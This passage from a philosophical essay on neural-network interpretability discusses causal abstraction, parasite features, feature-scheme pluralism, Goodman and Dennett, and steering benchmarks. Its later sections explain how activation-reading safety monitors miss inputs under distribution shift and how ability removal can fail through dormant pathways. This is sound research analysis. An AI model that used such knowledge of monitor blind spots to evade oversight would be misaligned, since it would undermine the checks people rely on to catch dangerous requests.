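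Searle thought a better definition of computation might rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but that it would miss the main problem, which is that people assign computations to physical things rather than discover them there. Chalmers accepts a small part of this. He agrees that an observer can choose which program to talk about, since a system usually runs several at once, but he holds that whether the system runs a given program doesn't depend on the observer. This weak pluralism about programs is informative only because, on Chalmers's account, very few physical systems run any particular complex program.

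### Running an algorithm and being explained by it

In their reply to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements any algorithm that some translation aligns with it, because the translation would let you control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

They compare two circuits for the task with two pairs. One checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The other computes the final answer directly from all four items and separately records whether the first pair matches. You can infer whether the second pair matches from the final answer and that record, so a reversible translation turns the second circuit into the first. But the second circuit never compares the second pair as a separate step. To make it behave as if the first pair matched, you have to change a value and also replace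 the rule that produces the final answer with one that looks only at the second pair.

The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and you show her a pair of arrows. If she has a general step for comparing two things, she should manage the arrows straight away. If she computes the whole answer in a single step, you have no particular reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues therefore judge explanations largely by how well they predict new cases, and they doubt that a translation foreign to the system's own workings will predict them well. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they think the best explanation depends partly on who wants it.

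This seems the right way to respond to the theorem, but it leaves open which translations to allow.

### Linear maps and parasites

The obvious proposal is to allow only linear maps. This has some basis in how networks are built, because a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which makes linearly encoded information easy to use. The Pythia experiments also support it. In the largest model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour linear maps, but that they can't formalise the intuition.

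Requiring maps to be linear excludes some things that it shouldn't. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss this arrangement.

It also lets in things it shouldn't, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine an ordinary English language model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so it has no effect. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

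In an example with invented numbers, the idle gender neuron g is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and the number direction n is −1 for any singular subject, with positive values producing a plural verb. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives the diagonals (g + n)/√2 and (g − n)/√2, as in scheme B. Suppose we run the model on a sentence about a man and replace only the value of (g + n)/√2 with its value from a sentence about a woman. In the original axes, g goes from −3 to 0 and n from −1 to 2, so the verb becomes plural. The swap has used the difference in g to change n, which the model itself never does, so the result wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

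Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found real examples. In Pythia 1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. They also studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a "carry the one" variable would make sense. 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not revealed such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

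There are good reasons to think this supposed carry variable is a parasite too. Ordinary sums, with and without a carry, lie in a region of activation space where the output doesn't change, so the swap has to push them out of that region to change the answer. No such push is needed with a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, because ordinary singular sentences already lie in the region that produces singular verbs. The researchers could also use the same difference between sums to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carry does.

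They prove that an invertible linear map can always produce a parasite if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. A feature must therefore pass interchange interventions to be genuine, but passing them is not enough, even with linear maps.

Whether a linear map succeeds and how the next layer uses its input are both facts about the network. But the rule that only linear maps count is an assumption about how networks store information, and it may hold for some networks and not others.

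### How simple is the whole explanation?

People want algorithms because they are simpler than networks. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, which isn't very useful. The alignments with random language models do use a simple algorithm, one short rule about the order of names, but the map that connects it to the model is a neural network several layers deep.

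It therefore makes sense to count the map as part of the explanation. The random and trained models then differ, because maps with only one or two layers became good enough as the largest Pythia model learned the task. The researchers' preference for short maps can't account for this difference, since they measured both models in the same way.

But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. If one map has two layers and an IIA of 95%, and another has four layers and an IIA of 99%, we have to choose a standard for how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. That choice will decide close cases, though only a very odd standard would favor a map that does the entire task by itself.

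Simplicity probably won't reduce the candidate algorithms to one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more node. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity identified a single explanation in their experiments. Peng and colleagues' theorem does identify a single dictionary by its size and the length of its descriptions, but it doesn't cover algorithms.

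### New names and new currencies

The non-linear maps that fitted random language models also worked on held-out sentences, but those sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names rather than found anything in the model that represents their order. This is compatible with their theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

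This constraint depends less on our preferences than the demand for linearity or simplicity does. Nobody can settle by convention whether a map trained on Juana and Kristi will work for other people. But researchers do have to decide which inputs belong to the same task. Geiger and colleagues mention a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and later work that tried prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An algorithm that fits the network for only one currency may still be right about that currency, but it doesn't explain how the model compares prices in general.

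Testing on new inputs doesn't reveal every bad explanation. The map for the carry variable also performed well on sums it wasn't trained on, because the directions it used were present for those sums too.

### The rest of the network

The evidence against the carry variable is that the rest of the model doesn't seem to need it. Llama normally gets 99.1% of the two-digit sums right. It still got 98.8% right when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. If the model depended on the map's dimensions to carry the one, it should have made many more mistakes. The test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

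Méloux and colleagues recommend a more general version of this check. In the original theory of causal abstraction, an explanation must account for all of the network's states, and anyone who omits a component must show that the omission makes no causal difference. The 85 circuits for XOR would be much harder to defend under this rule. Each can compute XOR alone, but they all run together in the intact network, so someone who favours one circuit must explain what the neurons outside it contribute.

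An explanation also has to match the algorithm's variables to the right parts of the network. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. To find out, researchers also have to assign each variable its own block of the network and test that assignment. In the hand-made network for XOR, this test distinguishes the reading with p as OR from the one with p as AND, even though both have the same rule.

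Removing a part, or swapping the values in a block, has the same effect whoever does it. But few explanations of real networks fit perfectly, so researchers must still decide how much error to accept. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a proposed model is from being a valid abstraction, once someone has specified which kinds of map are allowed.

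Several algorithms might pass all these tests. Méloux and colleagues compare this possibility with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but give identical predictions. A pluralist could reasonably call two such algorithms right. Calling them right would now be informative about the network, because the rule about names would have failed the same tests when applied to a model with random weights.

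## Predictions and interventions: what no choice of scheme can change

Two researchers can describe the same change to a network's activations in completely different terms and both be right. But the network then produces only one answer, and anyone who predicted a different one was wrong, whichever feature scheme they used. The example of the network that sorts coloured shapes shows why.

### One change in two schemes

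Scheme A describes each activation by its colour c and its shape s, and scheme B by the diagonals u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2. Suppose the next layer reads only c. It outputs "red" if c is positive, "blue" if c is negative, and nothing if c is zero. In scheme B, the output is "red" if u + v is positive and "blue" if it is negative.

Now run the network on a blue square and interfere with the activation in four different ways:

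| Change | (c, s) afterwards | (u, v) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, +1) | (0, −√2) | Blue |
| Blue to red, same shape | (+1, +1) | (√2, 0) | Red |
| Square to circle, same colour | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) | Blue |
| Set c to 0, keep s | (0, +1) | (1/√2, −1/√2) | None |
| Set v to 0, keep u | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | None |

The researchers write different numbers in their notebooks, but each can work out the last column from their own numbers, and their results always agree. The same is true of any two schemes linked by a reversible translation, however complicated. Let f be the rule that gives the output in scheme A, and let T translate A's coordinates into B's. The rule in scheme B is then "translate back with T⁻¹ and apply f". If an intervention moves the activation to a new point h′, a researcher using scheme A predicts f(h′). A researcher using scheme B calls the new point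 T(h′) and predicts f(T⁻¹(T(h′))), which equals f(h′) because T⁻¹ undoes T.

The proof is trivial, but it means that redescribing the activations can't make a false claim about the output true. Suppose a third researcher thinks the output follows shape. Turning the blue square into a blue circle should then change the answer, but it doesn't. In scheme B, the same change moves the activations from (0, −√2) to (−√2, 0). The sum u + v stays at −√2, so the answer still doesn't change. The researcher could keep the sentence "the output follows shape" by using "shape" to mean what everyone else means by "colour", but would then be agreeing that the output follows colour.

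The schemes differ on what counts as changing *one* feature. Going from blue to red changes one feature in scheme A and two in scheme B. Setting c to zero removes the colour and leaves the shape alone, while setting v to zero on a blue square removes both. On a red square v is already zero, so switching it off does nothing. Researchers often study a feature by switching it off, so those who use different schemes are running different experiments and will probably get different results. They disagree about the network only if they expect different outputs from the same change to the same numbers.

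All this assumes that the schemes translate exactly. SAEs leave things out, and a scheme that does so can be wrong. Suppose a scheme kept u and dropped v. A blue square and a red circle both have u = 0, so anyone using the scheme would have to predict the same output for both, but the network outputs "blue" for the square and "red" for the circle.

### What is relative about a cause

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causes in *Making Things Happen* (2003) helps to separate what depends on the scheme from what doesn't. For Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y (or its probabilities) while further interventions hold everything else in the set fixed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, an intervention is a suitable process from outside the system and needs no human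 action. For example, a cosmic ray that flipped the right bit of a computer's memory would count as an intervention.

If the variables are c and s, only c is a direct cause of the output, but if they are u and v, both are. Holding u at 0 and moving v from −√2 to √2 changes the output from "blue" to "red", and so does holding v at 0 and moving u over the same range. So "one feature causes the output" and "two features cause the output" are both right, relative to different variables. Woodward accepts that direct causes are relative in this way, which led a critic to complain that his theory makes causation depend on how people represent things. But Woodward also holds that there is "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". Since A and B agree about the result of every manipulation, they don't differ about the causal facts.

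A perverse choice of variables can still mislead people badly. Suppose someone describes the activations by s and u. To change s from +1 to −1 while holding u at 0, you have to change c from −1 to +1 as well, because c + s must stay at 0. The output flips, so relative to *these* variables shape is a direct cause of an output that never reads shape. (Woodward requires that an intervention not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. Someone using scheme A will object that this one does, through the colour, but a person who uses only s and u has no variable for that route.)

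The claim means only that turning a blue square into a red circle changes the output, which everyone already expected. It misleads people if they conclude from it that shape matters by itself and predict different outputs for a blue square and a blue circle. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found mislead people in much the same way.

Some claims about changing a feature are too vague to determine a result. Suppose someone asks what happens if we set v to zero on a blue square, without saying what to do about u. We could make the square red, turn it into a blue circle, or erase both its colour and its shape. All three make v zero, but the outputs are "red", "blue" and nothing, respectively.

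The same problem occurs in medicine. Total cholesterol includes two kinds that, in a standard example, have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* calls such a manipulation ambiguous, and notes that the ambiguity would remain even with no random error and no hidden common causes. Researchers can resolve it by specifying what happens to each part. This is easier in a network than in a patient, because a researcher can read and set every number in a layer.

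Eberhardt's *Green and grue causal variables* (2016) connects Goodman's colour words with the choice of causal variables. Peter Spirtes had shown that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well if each translates into the other, which suggests that neither is the correct set. Eberhardt extends this result to a general class of linear models, then explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between such sets.

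For the coloured shapes, interventions can't help us choose between the schemes, because researchers using either one predict every result correctly. Simplicity favours scheme A, which has one direct cause where B has two. Woodward thinks choosing variables on such grounds is compatible with objectivity. People may have different broad aims, such as explanation or mere prediction, but once they choose one, the system determines which variables serve it.

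### Authority and reliability

A pluralist can accept everything so far. Goodman agrees that some versions are wrong, and the calculation doesn't show that the world comes already divided into colours and shapes. The problem is his account of what makes a version wrong.

Goodman returns several times to the guard who shot his captives because they were moving around the sun. He thinks the story shows that wrong categories can be much worse than inconvenient. He adds that an order to shoot anyone who changed colour could have been just as deadly if the guard used abnormal colour words. (In such a vocabulary, a uniform that stayed green could count as changing colour at midnight.) He concludes that induction with categories such as "grue" is wrong "whatever may be the outcome".

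This is partly right, since a gambler who backs a horse because he likes its name has reasoned badly even if the horse wins. But for Goodman, an induction is right because it fits with practice, so he cares more that a test is authoritative than that it is reliable.

Authority is a good standard for judging the guard's mistake, because the officer who gave the order can say what he meant by "moves". If he meant movement relative to the ground, the guard used the wrong frame of reference. But the captives are dead in every frame of reference, and the officer can't decide whether the rifle was loaded. Even if he and the guard had followed every accepted procedure for checking rifles and concluded that this one was empty, it could still have killed a captive.

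A *monitor* is much more like the rifle than the order. It is a classifier that reads a model's activations as the model runs and raises an alarm when it detects something its builders are worried about, such as a request for help with a weapon. Suppose we want a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the network for coloured shapes receives something red, and our only examples are red squares and blue circles. On these examples c, s and u are all positive for red things and negative for blue ones, so a monitor that read any one of them would make no mistakes.

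The examples even seem to favour u, because scheme B describes them more sparsely. An SAE could quite naturally find the direction u, and researchers could quite naturally label it "red".

Then a red circle arrives, with c = +1, s = −1 and u = 0. A monitor that reads c raises the alarm, but one that reads s or u does not. The monitor that reads s also raises a false alarm for every blue square. The two schemes still translate perfectly into each other, and the monitors differ only in which single feature someone chose to rely on. A scheme can make a bad choice of feature look natural, but that doesn't make the monitor more accurate.

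Suppose researchers had called u "the red feature" for years, and had chosen their examples by the best accepted methods. Goodman counts a sample as fair if it is drawn in line with good practice, even if it doesn't match the whole. He could object that the examples included no red circles, but if nobody had yet come across one, the researchers might have met his standard. That would be a reasonable excuse after the monitor failed, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict whether the alarm would go off.

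Goodman doesn't ask more of a test because he rejects the demand for proof that our tests are reliable. He admits that preferring "green" to "grue" may look like rain-dancing, a ritual whose successes people celebrate and whose failures they dismiss. But he is right that nobody can prove our tests reliable without relying on induction, which is itself in question.

We can still test whether a rain dance or a barometer predicts rain better by recording what each leads people to expect every day for a year and checking it against the weather. The results can't prove that next year will be similar, but they distinguish two methods that might be equally trusted by the people who use them. Anyone who thinks the results give no reason to prefer the barometer has given up on induction altogether, which Goodman had not done.

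Earlier in the same chapter, Goodman himself asks for reliability. He says that attraction by a magnet is a good test for iron, but not a conclusive one. We don't have to understand why it works if we are satisfied that there is "a reasonably reliable correlation" between being attracted and being iron. He explains that before anyone knew what iron was made of, the correlation was with the results of other tests or with an existing division of things into iron and not iron.

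This would be a sensible standard for a monitor too. We can compare its alarms with a separate check of what the network received, and the alarms can fail to match that check no matter how much authority the monitor has.

### What does the frustrating

Goodman's best reply is that practice changes. He says good practice depends on habit "in continual revision under frustration and invention". People may blame bad luck if a few well-made predictions fail, but prominent or numerous failures give them reason to change what they count as good practice. After enough red circles, researchers would stop calling u the red feature and stop treating a monitor that reads it as authoritative. In the long run, then, the tests they treat as authoritative might be the ones that work.

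This fairly describes how researchers behave. Many stopped trusting a neuron's top ten sentences after seeing how easily such sets could mislead them. But the description makes authority depend on something else, which Goodman needs to explain. The practice didn't frustrate itself, because everyone who followed it expected an alarm, and the researchers didn't wish for silence either.

Goodman could answer that one version conflicts with another, since calling the object a red circle and the alarm silent is also describing them. That is true, but the researchers had accepted all the relevant words in advance, along with the rule that red things should set off the alarm. Nothing they had accepted implied that they would have to report a silent alarm, which was determined by the weights and the input.

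Researchers could avoid reporting that the monitor misses red circles by changing their words, for instance by deciding that red circles don't count as red. The monitor would then be right about "red" in the new sense. This may not matter if the monitor is used to sort bathroom tiles. But if it is used to catch requests for help with weapons, and the researchers stop counting the ones it misses as requests about weapons, the model will still answer them.

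At one point Goodman suggests that if a belief were totally and permanently credible, any divergence from the truth "could never matter to us at all". Imagine a village with a slow, tasteless poison in its well. Everyone believes the water is safe, every test available to them supports this, and nobody will ever find out otherwise. They all die young. The divergence between their belief and the truth matters enormously to them, although they never learn of it. (He later replaced this discussion with a very different one in a book with Catherine Elgin, so it would be unfair to treat it as his final view.)

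A critic can put this much weight on results without defining truth as usefulness. Goodman has good objections to that definition, since some falsehoods are very useful, some truths are useless, and usefulness depends on your purpose in a way that truth doesn't. We can use predictions to test a version without defining truth in terms of them, just as we can use a magnet to test for iron without defining iron as whatever a magnet attracts.

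The argument requires only that once people have settled what to change and what to measure, they can't choose the result. It also doesn't assume that the world comes already labeled. Goodman could accept that people can't choose the result, as one more restraint on versions, and still refuse to talk of a world apart from them. But he would have to give up the idea that a test needs authority more than reliability.

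### Patterns that win bets

Daniel Dennett developed a kind of pluralism that includes this restraint. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) begins with a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. You can always transmit the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if it shows five black bars with a few specks of noise, you can send a rule for drawing the bars and a list of the exceptions, which is much shorter. Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

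People can use different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern to bet on the next dot, and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and bets with a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones can answer that he makes just as much money with less work, and that betting on an illusion would have left him broke. Dennett thinks the choice between the patterns depends on factors like how dangerous errors are and how much effort you can put in. Researchers face a similar trade-off when they choose the size of an SAE's dictionary.

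Dennett also argues that rival interpretations of a person's beliefs can make conflicting predictions. This is a sharper disagreement than Donald Davidson's comparison allows, since he likened such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones both predict the behaviour of a woman named Ella very well, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones doesn't. At least one of them is wrong about that. Yet if each is right in some of the cases where they disagree, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would improve his predictions, there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

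Schemes A and B are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, since nobody could ever win a bet by using one instead of the other. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds are closer to Brown and Jones, because each leaves out something different. Similarly, two monitors might each catch 90% of dangerous requests but miss different ones. On Dennett's account both could have found real patterns, and it may be pointless to argue over which has found *the* feature for danger. A particular request was still dangerous or not, and if it was, the monitor that stayed silent got it wrong. (Anyone who has both monitors should probably run both.)

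Dennett uses the same standard to exclude systems whose only support is popularity. Although astrologers have an elaborate set of patterns and plenty of customers, he says nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". This is awkward for Goodman, who described proposing a new set of categories as more like selling than arguing. An up-to-date nautical chart helps sailors off the coast of Maine more than a road map of Kansas does, regardless of how well either one sells.

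In a footnote, Dennett goes further, saying that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby discovered a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign at a restaurant, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts crowd size better than its colour does, and you can check this by varying the sign.

In neural networks, inferring cause from prediction is less safe. The idle neuron that Sutter and colleagues imagined predicts the subject's gender perfectly, but changing its value does not affect the output. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a feature predicts something and whether changing it has the expected effect.

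### Detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on two tasks on a large scale, using two sizes of the model Gemma 2. The first task is concept detection, in which a method uses the model's activations to identify when a concept is present. The second is steering, in which a method pushes the model towards writing about the concept.

Prompting (asking the model in words) steered better than every other method, and finetuning (training the model further) came second. The best methods for detection worked on the activations. One of them was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, which was a disappointment for anyone who hoped that SAEs had found the internal variables that control a model's output.

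Different methods can be best for monitoring and for steering. In the network for coloured shapes, u was a bad monitor for red things because it missed the red circles, but it works quite well for steering. Adding 2√2 to u raises both c and s by 2, so a blue circle at (−1, −1) moves to (+1, +1) and the network outputs "red". A blue square at (−1, +1) moves to (+1, +3), and the output is again "red". The square's shape coordinate is now 3, a value no real object has, which could cause trouble if another part of the network used that coordinate. The idle gender neuron would make an excellent monitor but can't steer anything.

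Part of the trouble with steering by SAE latents may come from how people choose them. A label that describes the inputs that activate a latent may be a poor guide to what the latent does, which is a problem for the obvious method of picking a latent whose label matches the concept. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method in which a language model judges which latents are worth steering with, using evidence about both the inputs that activate each latent and how the output changes when someone intervenes on it.

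The test used 500 pairs from AxBench and latents from one layer of the smaller Gemma model. The measure combines the steering scores with the proportion of pairs kept, and on this measure the new selection did 23.2% better than using every pair and 30.5% better than an earlier filter based on an output score. (If both percentages refer to the same measure, the earlier filter did slightly worse than no filter at all.)

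Both filters used the same scores and the same texts, which the model had already generated, so the model's behaviour could not have differed between them. The whole gain came from choosing better latents under a fixed steering procedure. A better description of a latent can help you avoid picking one that does the wrong thing, but it doesn't change what the latent does.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. It uses AxBench's ratings to assess steering in two layers of a Gemma model, with material from several Stack Exchange forums. The disagreement is partly about standards, because someone has to choose the concepts, layers and models, and a person or another language model has to judge whether a text is about a concept. SAEs might do better than the baselines under one reasonable set of choices and worse under another, and a pluralist can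 accept both results.

What the model wrote, however, doesn't depend on the raters. *Steering LLMs?* includes randomly chosen steered texts, and the steering is strong enough to have a visible effect, whether or not it matches the label. This is good practice because a reader who distrusts the ratings can read the texts.

Detection becomes much harder when the new inputs differ from the old ones (*distribution shift*). The red circle was a very small example, and the failures in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* were examples in real models. Latents that reappear across random seeds contribute more to the model's predictions, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular latent will keep its meaning on unfamiliar text.

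Researchers can also claim too much about causes from results on familiar data. Barez and colleagues describe how, between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a rich catalogue of the information in models' activations. They warn that we still need to think carefully about what the presence of information shows. Its presence may be enough for a monitor, if the information stays readable on new inputs. Steering the model also requires that the rest of the network use that information.

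Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that many explanations fit a network if they all let us predict and control it. They describe a dispute about interventions that may work by activating a dormant pathway, a route through the network that it doesn't normally use. Critics said an explanation based on such an intervention misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied that the method still gives successful predictions and control. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once people say what they want the explanation for.

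That answer is good enough if you only want to change the output by the same intervention. But suppose you want to remove a dangerous ability from a model and have found a direction that seems to control it. If the direction works only through a dormant pathway, the model will keep the ability after you delete the direction, because the ability never depended on that pathway. The critics and the defenders would have agreed on what happens when you push the model along that direction, but the defenders would have wrongly predicted that deleting it would remove the ability.
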